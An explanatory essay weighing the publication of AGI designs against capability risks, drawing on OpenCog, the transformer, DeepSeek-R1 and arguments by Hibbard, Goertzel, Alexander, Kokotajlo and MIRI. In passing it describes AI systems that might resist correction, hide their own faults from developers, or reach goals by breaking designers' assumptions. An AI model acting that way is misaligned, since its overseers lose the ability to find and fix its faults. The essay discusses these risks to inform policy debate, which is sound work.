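# Publishing AGI Designs: Safety Benefits, Capability Risks and the Disclosure Trade-off

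## What does it mean to publish an AGI design?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Building such a system was the original goal of mid-twentieth-century AI research, and several groups pursue it today. A group that believes it knows how to build AGI has to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal. Publishing the design may bring money, collaborators and critics who catch mistakes. It may also help rivals, including those who take little care over safety, and the group cannot take the information back.

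The group would be publishing a design, meaning the ideas, architecture and training method from which a capable team could build a system. The architecture is how the system's parts are arranged, and the training method is the procedure by which it learns from data. A design differs from model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its developer hasn't explained how to make another. Disclosure means making technical information available outside the group that produced it, whether to the public or to a chosen few, so a private briefing to a government counts.

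Both capability research and safety research go into an AGI design. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. Safety research makes them behave as intended or limits the harm they can do. Much of the argument about publishing is over which of the two it helps more.

Not everyone defines AGI by human performance. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI designs since the 1990s, early on defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) treats the human level as a somewhat arbitrary waypoint. For disclosure, the choice of definition matters less than the fact that nobody knows whether a design is right until somebody builds the system. A group deciding whether to publish is therefore acting on a belief that may be wrong.

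### Levels of disclosure

A developer can stop at several points between silence and giving everything away.

| What the developer discloses | What a capable reader can do with it | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The bare fact that something works | Drop other approaches and put people and money on this one | The idea |
| The key idea | Start experiments in the right direction | A form of the idea that works in practice |
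| The architecture | Write the model in software | A way to train it |
| The training recipe: data, settings, order of stages | Attempt a replication | Working software, the data, computing power |
| The code | Run the training, alter it, test the alterations | The data and computing power |
| The model weights | Use the model at once and adapt it by further training | The design, if the developer kept it back |

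The first level is hard to withhold for long, since a company that sells a system shows every customer and competitor that it can be built. The step from a written recipe to code is larger than it looks. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, that other researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper, because the settings are difficult to tune and computing hardware differs. She concluded that papers and data are more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share. Language models have since become competent programmers, so the step is probably smaller now.

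Weights fit awkwardly at the bottom of the table because someone who downloads them can use and modify the model but may learn little about how to build a better one. A developer could also publish a complete recipe and withhold the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides a separate scale for the release of finished systems, with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A company that sells answers to anyone who pays can be near the middle of this scale while its training method remains an algorithmic secret, meaning an unpublished method that lets a developer get more capability from the same computing power.

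### Dimensions of openness

The table also leaves out most of what an organisation might reveal about itself. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) described openness more broadly, as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A developer can be open about its source code, its science (the algorithms and insights that normally go into papers), its data, its safety techniques, the capabilities of its systems, and its goals. For example, a laboratory might publish its safety methods and test scores but keep all its code private.

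Openness is a matter of degree. Bostrom judged that the leading developers of the time were very open but could have gone further. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and sometimes released the code with it. A more open laboratory could have put always-on webcams and microphones in its offices, or hired out its staff to help other groups with similar problems. Timing also matters, because a paper published two years after a discovery helps rivals less than the same paper published on the day. Some disclosure happens without anyone choosing it. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns between employers among the important ways ideas spread.

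He separated the dimensions because he expected them to have different effects. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both current and future generations. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could make the race to build advanced AI closer. Krakovna similarly distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She also suggested that a developer could publish the code for the objective function, which specifies what the system is to achieve, but withhold the optimisation code that achieves it. This would let outsiders check the system's objective without learning how it is optimised.

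### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel has long wanted to keep early AGI out of the hands of centralised bodies with narrow goals, and over three decades his work has moved down the table toward fuller disclosure. His books of the 1990s disclosed little beyond key ideas. They contained high-level sketches of AI designs but, as Goertzel and colleagues concede, "nothing concrete enough to be directly implemented" without many further hard decisions. In 2008 his team released significant portions of a working system as open-source software under the name OpenCog, and outside contributors began to build on it.

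The core of OpenCog is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a network. Unlike links in an ordinary network, which join two points, links in the Atomspace can join many points. They can also point to other links or to whole regions of the network, which lets the Atomspace represent statements about statements. Separate processes for logical reasoning, program learning, allocating attention and other tasks all work on this common store.

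OpenCog was hard to use and scale. When two developers connected it to a neural-network library, OpenCog ran far slower than the networks. Around 2020 the team began to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon, with a new programming language called MeTTa. MeTTa programs are part of the Atomspace and can rewrite it. In a small example from the paper, a user stores the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, then asks for anything that fits the pattern "$x is a robot". The program finds Sophia and uses the match to create a new statement about her. Because programs and knowledge are the same kind of object, a Hyperon system could in principle inspect and revise its own reasoning rules.

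The OpenCog team published its theory, architecture and code, along with a tentative roadmap and a list of unsolved problems. It believes the design has the breadth to reach human-level AGI and beyond, but the published material did not demonstrate that the parts produce general intelligence when they run together at scale. Because the design's central claim remains unproven, OpenCog's very full disclosure is weak evidence about what would happen if someone published a design that works.

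### The transformer

The second example is nearly the reverse. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed the transformer to improve machine translation (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). They did not present this architecture as a step towards AGI, but the large language models of the following years were based on it.

Earlier translation systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, each step waiting for the one before. The transformer drops this and relies on attention, a way of letting every position in a text draw on every other position at once, so that a computer can do the work in parallel. Each position produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares each query with all the keys and uses the results to decide how much of each value to take:

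$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $QK^T$ holds the comparison scores, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. The scores are first divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of each key, because longer keys give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where the model hardly learns. A reader who had only the main idea, attention without recurrence, would have had to find such details by trial and error.

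"Attention Is All You Need" gives the number of layers (six in each half of the model) and the formula for the learning rate. The training data were standard public sets, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The larger model trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The paper also reports the results of changing one component at a time and links to the training code.

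So the paper contained almost everything a competent team would have needed to rebuild the translation system within weeks. But it didn't show what else the architecture was good for, and nobody deciding in 2017 whether to publish it could have judged its importance from the results. Vaswani and colleagues tested the architecture on translation and on parsing English grammar, and their largest model had 213 million parameters (the individual numbers among the weights). The base model behind DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion, roughly 3,000 times as many.

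### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, about four months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains how DeepSeek trained a language model to reason this way without first showing it human examples of reasoning.

They took a large model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program rewarded the ones that reached the correct result in the required format, and the method then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

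$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right and only correctness counts, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high scorers more likely and the low scorers less so. After 10,400 rounds of this, the model's average score on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself came from a longer sequence that alternated such training with learning from selected examples, partly to make the reasoning readable.

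Guo and colleagues disclose much more than the method. They give the settings, the reward rules and the number of questions of each type. They also describe two approaches that failed for them: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and a search technique borrowed from game-playing programs. The table above has no row for reports of failure, though they can save a rival months of work. DeepSeek also published the weights and the code for running the model.

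DeepSeek did not list the training code among its releases, so a builder would have had to write that software, a substantial engineering task at this scale. The builder would also have needed a strong model to start from. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the mathematics contest. One possible reason is that when all 16 answers are wrong, none scores better than the others, so the training has no answer to reinforce. The method also needs a program that can check answers reliably. Such a program is available for sums but much harder to build for essays, and the team left extending the method to such tasks as an open problem.

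For a builder with limited resources, R1's weights were more useful than the published training method. When DeepSeek applied that kind of training directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, the model scored 47.0% on the same contest. DeepSeek trained another model of that size on R1's answers instead, and it scored 72.6%.

DeepSeek released R1's weights without the outside filter it uses to review suspicious conversations. On the company's own test of 1,120 questions, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe without the filter, compared with 8.5% with it. DeepSeek described how the filter works and recommended that others build something similar, but a careless user can skip this step. R1 also poses a problem for Krakovna's proposal to publish the objective and withhold the rest, because R1's objective, which rewarded only a correct, properly formatted final answer, was a large part of the discovery.

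### Separate questions about publishing

Disagreements about disclosure often mix several questions. One is whether publication brings AGI sooner, and another is whether it helps safety research as much as capability research. A third is who ends up with the idea. A careless developer would build a powerful system without adequate safeguards, whatever its intentions, while a hostile developer would build or use one to do harm. Secrecy keeps a design from either of them only until the design leaks or another group rediscovers it independently.

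Publishing a design can affect competition between developers differently than it affects the pace of progress. A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the developer's present capability. Bostrom expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the pace of progress, but thought it could shorten leads considerably, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. A front-runner with a short lead has little time to pause for testing before others catch up.

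Publishing also affects funding and hiring. A secret method may be worth a great deal to investors, yet many researchers prefer employers who let them publish. All of these considerations depend on who is choosing. Bostrom distinguished between a general rule that pushes every developer towards openness and one developer's decision to publish more than its rivals do. The general rule might weaken the incentive to invest in research, while the single decision would leave most of that incentive in place. The holder of an unpublished design faces the second kind of choice.

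## Why have some AGI designers argued for publishing?

Many early arguments for publishing AGI designs came from researchers who were working on such designs or hoped to influence them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Open Source AI* (2008) that an open-source design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation.

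Hibbard's worry about corruption starts from the division of labour. Most people can't draft laws or run large companies, so they rely on agents such as elected officials and managers, who may serve their own interests instead. The usual protection is transparency, which lets the public see what its agents are doing. Hibbard thought that designers of superhuman AI act for all of humanity, whether or not the law treats them that way, and that the stakes would make corruption very tempting. He concluded that these designers owe the public transparency, including an open design.

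The open design is the weakest part of that conclusion. The public can check an official through accounts and minutes, and a developer could publish its goals, decisions and test results but keep its training method private. Krakovna raised a related objection after Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues launched a petition alongside their article *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. In her reply to Hibbard's message *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), she supported transparency about how AI is used and how it works. But she thought open-sourcing advanced systems was dangerous, because laypeople could do harm with buggy code and bad actors could misuse it.

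In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard pointed to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which trade secrecy let the company misrepresent what its software did. The scandal is a good reason not to take a developer's word. However, outside engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the code, so access for testing can provide some of the scrutiny Hibbard wanted from open source.

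Hibbard knew that malicious or incompetent people could also use a public design. He expected benign builders to outcompete them, after which "good guy" AIs would hold back the "bad guy" AIs. His argument assumed that AI would progress gradually to human level, and that years or decades might then pass before any explosive increase in intelligence. It also relied on democratic governments, which he thought had far greater technological resources than any other institution. By 2016, however, his ally Goertzel judged that big technology companies were far outpacing secret government laboratories.

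Hibbard also rejected the analogy with nuclear and biological weapons, although he accepted that secrecy about them had arguably helped. He argued that an elite that uses such weapons destroys productive capacity and loses legitimacy, whereas one that uses superhuman AI selfishly becomes more powerful without destroying anything it needs. He therefore considered secret AI worse than secret weapons. The same difference also makes a published AI design more attractive to a hostile developer than a published weapon design, a risk he did not take into account.

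### How openness could change the system

Goertzel's most direct defence of publishing is *Transparent AGI* (2016), a blog post answering critics of the petition. Some had complained that large companies would buy anyone who made real progress. Goertzel replied that some people, like OpenAI's backers, are already rich, and others, like his own OpenCog group, are too "crazy / idealistic" to sell. OpenAI turned out to be a poor example, since it had become a company worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Goertzel had himself noticed that OpenAI was not committed to staying open.

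The more serious complaint was that publishing gives bad people access to AGI. Goertzel conceded that, for any specific AGI system, it might be safer to leave it with a chosen group. That depends on how good the group really is, how many clever but malevolent or irresponsible people there are, how much computing the system needs, and whether the rest of the world would fight over the secret.

But asking only who should hold the design assumes that open and closed development would produce the same one. Goertzel argued that the way people develop an AGI affects how robust and beneficial it becomes. He expected open development to produce a better design, because a more diverse group would work on it without a particular commercial goal. Even harmless business goals, he thought, lead people to overlook some promising directions and some risks. A small expert group that disliked the public version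 could still fork it, which means copying the code and perfecting its own version.

Careless developers can fork the code too, and they'll finish sooner if they skip the testing. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) imagined an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human intelligence that would hold back more dangerous AI until people understood it better. They acknowledged that a rival team might fork the same OpenCog code to launch a rapidly self-improving AGI.

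Goertzel and Pitt did not think anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, meaning one that acts for human benefit, but they thought developers could improve the odds. Several of their nine methods depend on many outsiders taking part:

- **Connecting the AGI to the "Global Brain".** This is their name for the combined system of people, computers and the internet. Many people could teach the AGI ethics at the same time, for instance by interacting with characters it controls in online games.
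- **Blending divergent views.** Because people disagree about values, they should explore possible futures together in detail. Mediators used this method in South Africa at the end of apartheid. The aim is a view in which everyone recognises the essentials of their own, which an average would not provide.
- **Creating a community of AGIs.** If one system went wrong, others with similar ethics could correct it, especially if they could inspect each other's thinking. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that this fails if one system suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest.
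- **Developing ethics alongside the software.** Researchers would revise both as they learned from working systems.

Most of this depends more on public access to a system than on public knowledge of its design. A million people could teach an AGI through a game without knowing how it learns. The community of AGIs comes closer to being a reason to publish, because somebody has to build the other members, but one company could run them all.

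Goertzel and Pitt's last method was to develop AGI sooner. If they are right, one of the main objections to publication, that it speeds up development, becomes a point in its favor. They argued in 2012 that the same ideas would produce slower progress with the computers and tools of the time than with those available ten years later, so they wanted serious work to begin while ethical theory could still keep up. Their reasoning supports haste less strongly now, because someone with a working design already has access to much of the fast hardware they wanted to get ahead of.

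### Whether the open-source record transfers

Goertzel's main evidence that openness produces better systems was Linux, the operating system that volunteers and companies develop in public. He accepted that commercial projects have usually made better user interfaces, but he thought AGI was more like an operating system's core or a machine-learning library, where progress takes deep technical expertise and open projects have done well. In their petition article, Goertzel and colleagues added that no company or government laboratory can match the range of cultures and professions in a large open project. They also said that people in poorer countries could adapt open AI to local needs without waiting for a company to find it profitable.

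Hibbard drew on his experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and describes as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. His fears about releasing it never came true, and its users' generosity kept surprising him, while mistrust troubled the community around a proprietary system in his department. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from software that few people would want to misuse.

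Linux is better evidence, but programmers can find and fix its faults on ordinary computers, whereas demonstrating a suspected fault in the training method of a very large model may require a data centre. OpenCog is more relevant to AGI, but its team still had to rebuild it later despite help from outside contributors, though this may only be because the design was difficult.

Linux developers can also repair faults after release, which may not be possible with AGI. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2015) observed that Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers towards a cliff after years of work by Google's engineers and testing by tens of millions of users. Google could patch such errors, but a system more capable than its makers might resist correction. Goertzel and Pitt partly anticipated this problem by proposing that early self-improvement be slow and closely involve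 people. The Linux record is therefore most relevant to the period when AI systems are still weak enough to fix.

### What many readers can find

Hibbard wanted many people to read AGI designs because he doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly. He argued that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof about its intentions would also have to cover what it can achieve there. He thought the next best protection was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, other mathematicians would need to see it to find its mistakes.

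Goertzel and Pitt relied on a saying from open-source programming, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They also argued that outside theorists can't find specific flaws in a design they can't see. The saying is about coding errors, which are a different kind of fault from flaws in a design. A careful reader can often see where code doesn't do what its author intended, but somebody has to look. The Heartbleed security flaw sat in the public code of OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

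A program with a design flaw does what its author intended, but the intention was mistaken. Goertzel and colleagues pointed out that experimental AI systems had already reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions. A reader can catch some of these flaws by reading the design. For instance, anyone who reads DeepSeek's reward rule can see that it ignored the reasoning behind an answer. But researchers mostly have to run the model to find out what it will learn from the rule.

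Neither Hibbard nor Goertzel and Pitt measured how often outside readers find design flaws, though publication would probably expose some. For trained models, the many-readers argument is at least as strong a reason to let outsiders test the system as it is to publish the design.

### One trick or a complex system

Goertzel thought much of the disagreement depended on how AGI will work, a point he credited to Hibbard. He saw a reasonable argument for secrecy if a fairly small, simple design gives anyone who "knows the trick" far better performance than anything before it, provided one trusts the group that holds the trick. He saw much less reason for secrecy if AGI emerges from many different components working together.

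One reason for publishing was the risk of leaks, because a complex system would take years to develop, and companies lose staff and are bad at keeping secrets for that long. The other was that a complex system gives a large community more to do. Academics and hobbyists could look after components that no company considers critical to its business.

The point about leaks is less convincing than it looks, because complexity may protect a secret. An employee can take a simple trick to a new job, but a rival that learns about one component of a complex system still has to build the rest. Leaks do make secrecy less effective than its supporters hope, but that doesn't mean publishing improves the system.

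Today's systems combine relatively simple ideas with vast computing power, so they fall between Goertzel's two cases. Alexander expected something like this in 2015, when he suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles, perhaps enough for the intelligence of a cow, and could then reach human level and beyond mostly by making the system larger. On this view, the principles are the dangerous part because a careless developer with a supercomputer could use them as soon as they were public.

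Hibbard replied that the scale of computing required offers protection. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump in capability. Making the AI larger might also take disproportionately more resources, since in mammals the number of connections per neuron rises with brain volume. Governments could detect a secret project from its computing and its dealings with the outside world. He later added, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, that algorithms alone do not give bad actors a big advantage, because they also need data and reveal themselves by gathering it.

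If Hibbard is right about computing, small hostile groups can do little with a published design until costs fall. But large companies and governments, whose narrow goals worried Goertzel, can use it immediately. Volunteers may understand the idea just as well and still be unable to build the system. DeepSeek-R1 needed much more than its reward rule, so a defender of Goertzel could fairly answer that modern systems don't depend on a single idea. But DeepSeek employed the people who supplied the rest, so it did not need the large open community that Goertzel had in mind.

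### Goertzel's three risks

Goertzel ended up with a choice between a worse AGI that a closed group owns and a better, open AGI that nobody owns. He then compared three ways for things to go wrong:

| Who gets the AGI | Where Goertzel expected more risk |
|---|---|
| A nasty group | Open development, on the face of it |
| A group with broadly beneficial goals | Closed development, if openness makes AGI more robust and beneficial |
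| A group with narrow goals, such as profit or national security | Closed development, and more strongly |

He also considered how the world might react to a closed AGI. A commercial one might look like a tool for manipulating people on behalf of an elite, which could provoke public anger and attacks by hackers. A military one could start an arms race.

The comparison covers how likely each failure is but not how bad it would be. It also depends heavily on the claim that openness improves the system. Publishing increases the number of holders of a design, and a company with narrow goals can still take the design, improve it privately and deploy it for profit. Openness is therefore safer overall only if it makes each holder's system safer by enough to outweigh the larger number of holders.

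Goertzel strongly suspected that publishing was the better choice, but he did not claim to have a conclusive argument. He suggested that a decision tree with probabilities on its branches might clarify the issues, though he didn't fill one in. He does show that deciding whether to publish requires considering how secrecy affects the system and the people who keep it secret, as well as the risk that bad people could get the design.

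### Power in few hands

Another argument for openness is that AGI would give too much power to whoever controlled it. When OpenAI (2015) launched as a non-profit that December, it described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be widely and evenly distributed. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

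*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects private messages in which the founders gave more of their reasoning. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The following month he proposed using the first general AI for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technical chief, wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

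This assumes that people can control their AIs and that no system pulls far ahead of the others, both of which Alexander doubted. It also assumes that sharing the technology makes capabilities roughly equal. Hibbard supported openness but did not expect it to have that effect. He thought the first powerful AIs would earn money and use it to buy more intelligence, which would increase their advantage, and that a few large systems would end up shaping the world. He wanted transparency so that the public could oversee those systems.

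OpenAI's commitment to openness also had limits from the start. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's announcement that it wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Before the launch, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Brockman thought it best to give research away in the short term but not necessarily later. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had already written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

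Musk sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of betraying its mission, and in May 2026 a court dismissed his claims because he had filed too late. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's message as evidence that the mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. The founding documents are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's founders feared concentrated power, but much weaker evidence that they thought anyone should publish a complete AGI design.

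Alexander thought the fear was exaggerated. He argued that if a company became even a quarter as powerful as the government, the government would probably notice and act. This argument is weaker if the government is part of the project.

### Too few people checking

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, predicts that a company with AGI will probably try to hide it while using it to automate research. He expects the company's leaders to fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. They would probably tell the White House, because a president who was already involved would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. He guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability about three to nine months after it arrives.

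Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did calculations and concluded that it would not. He expects AGI developers to have equally serious arguments with fewer calculations to settle them, because nobody has laws that predict a system's goals from its training.

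He worries most about faults that lead a system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. A single such fault could be catastrophic once the system has broad access and is more capable than its developers. If the system works as intended, the same small group gains unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse that power, for example to avoid trial for earlier reckless decisions.

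Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he expected it to intensify the race to AGI. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo proposes partial disclosure. Developers would publish their systems' capabilities and a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models developers use internally, but terrorists would not get the weights. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the systems. He accepts that it would also help some bad actors learn things sooner, and he is not confident in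 the details.

These measures would address the shortage of checkers without publishing the training method. Kokotajlo's change of mind about the race doesn't justify publishing it either. A rival already working as hard as it can may gain little from hearing that a competitor has AGI, but it could still move faster with the competitor's design.

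## Why have others argued for secrecy?

The case for secrecy starts from a fear of careless developers. *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander's reply to OpenAI's launch, opens with an invented history that illustrates this fear. In 1920, a group of elites worries that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they develop a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts and post the instructions to every household in the world. Any builder who makes a mistake blows up half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed. Alexander argued that sharing a technology can prevent a monopoly and still be a terrible idea if any one holder can destroy everyone by accident.

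OpenAI's founders had discussed what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their work, but Alexander was more worried about a careless developer than a hostile one. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his design, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

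The argument has four premises:

1. A safe AGI takes longer to build than an unsafe one.
2. Near human level, an AI system's abilities grow so fast that nobody has time to respond. Alexander called this a "hard takeoff".
3. Somebody with enough computing power would use a published design without doing the safety work.
4. That person would not get the design in time if nobody published it.

By this reasoning, publishing the design makes it more likely that the first very powerful AI will be unsafe. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies the same argument to OpenAI. It argues that by sharing results, OpenAI made it easier to create close competitors to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that some of them might care less about safety.

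### Which premises the critics reject

Much of the case for secrecy depends on a hard takeoff. If abilities grow slowly, an unsafe system will probably show its faults while people can still correct them. Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff came mostly from evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears. Getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands of years. He concluded that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter lie within a narrow range, which an AI could cross quickly. The comparison is weak evidence because people tens of thousands of years ago probably had brains much like ours, so the progress from spears to bombs came mainly from knowledge people passed on.

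A hard takeoff would also make testing more difficult. Alexander doubted that a developer could test an AI with the intelligence of a cow and expect it to stay stable up to superhuman level, because a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble.

Hibbard rejected the idea of a hard takeoff. The OpenAI founders hoped that many AIs would keep bad actors in check, which also assumes that no hard takeoff occurs. Hibbard's argument about computing power counts against the third premise, but only for developers who lack that power.

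Goertzel questioned the gap between safe and unsafe systems because he expected open development to make a design more robust. Kokotajlo objected to Alexander's assumption that the people who keep the secret will be the careful ones. Secrecy doesn't help if Dr. Amoral has the design and Dr. Good doesn't. Others doubt that secrecy would keep the design from careless developers for long, because those developers could steal or rediscover it.

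Alexander accepted that openness would be better if progress were slow and AI were easy to control. But he thought a company with too much power was far less bad than human extinction. Many safety researchers took the danger of concentrated power more seriously. Krakovna observed in 2016 that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a small group create AGI and choose its values.

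### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the Musk v. Altman court record. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. He had a competitive interest in the matter because DeepMind was a rival laboratory.

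Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied by restating Alexander's case without disputing it. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming amounts of hardware to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, but he thought the possibility was reason enough for OpenAI to become less open over time. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

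When OpenAI quoted this email in 2024, it stopped just before the remark about recruitment, which gave a reason for publishing unrelated to safety or to spreading power. Outsiders in 2016 could reasonably have read OpenAI's papers as a sign that its leaders believed in openness at every stage, when at least one of them saw it as temporary and useful for hiring. Sutskever and Alexander largely agreed about finished designs. They were also fairly close on early results, since Alexander ends his essay hoping that OpenAI had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

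### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, applied this kind of caution to its own research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's policy as the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous AI research.

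In 2017, MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to the training methods behind modern neural networks. It wanted systems that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers had no AGI design to hide. They wrote software to test their ideas, but guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

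Soares worried that ideas about alignment might turn out to be ideas about capability. One of the two mathematical examples he used to explain the problem was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The user learns how large the error could be, but the computer doesn't run faster. If alignment ideas are like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

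Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody can sort pictures of cats with it alone and a programmer can build a network that sorts them without thinking much about probability. An alignment idea of this kind could help someone build more capable systems many years later. Soares thought it was very hard to recognise such ideas in advance, so he favoured delaying publication, potentially for a very long time.

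Soares acknowledged that the worry about someone turning a new theory into a more capable system is smaller if AGI is close, because existing methods would probably produce AGI first. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. His reason for secrecy was therefore strongest for theoretical work with decades to spread. A working AGI design is different because its holder already knows that it increases capability.

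Another reason for the policy was its effect on the researchers. MIRI's staff reported that they shied away from ideas if they hadn't yet worked out how those ideas might affect capability. MIRI then tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. People said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers before releasing it. All of this evidence comes from researchers' reports about their own thinking, and it doesn't show that their ideas were better.

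Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from MIRI's early work. He compared it to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could only explain it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations. MIRI believed it had to work quickly and would rather spend its time doing new research than explaining half-formed ideas.

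This argument is hard to reconcile with the worry about capability, because if outsiders can't do much with MIRI's early ideas, publishing them is unlikely to help a careless developer either. Soares would answer that the danger comes later, since nobody knows what an idea will lead to in five or ten years. But safety researchers would also have that time to find a good use for it.

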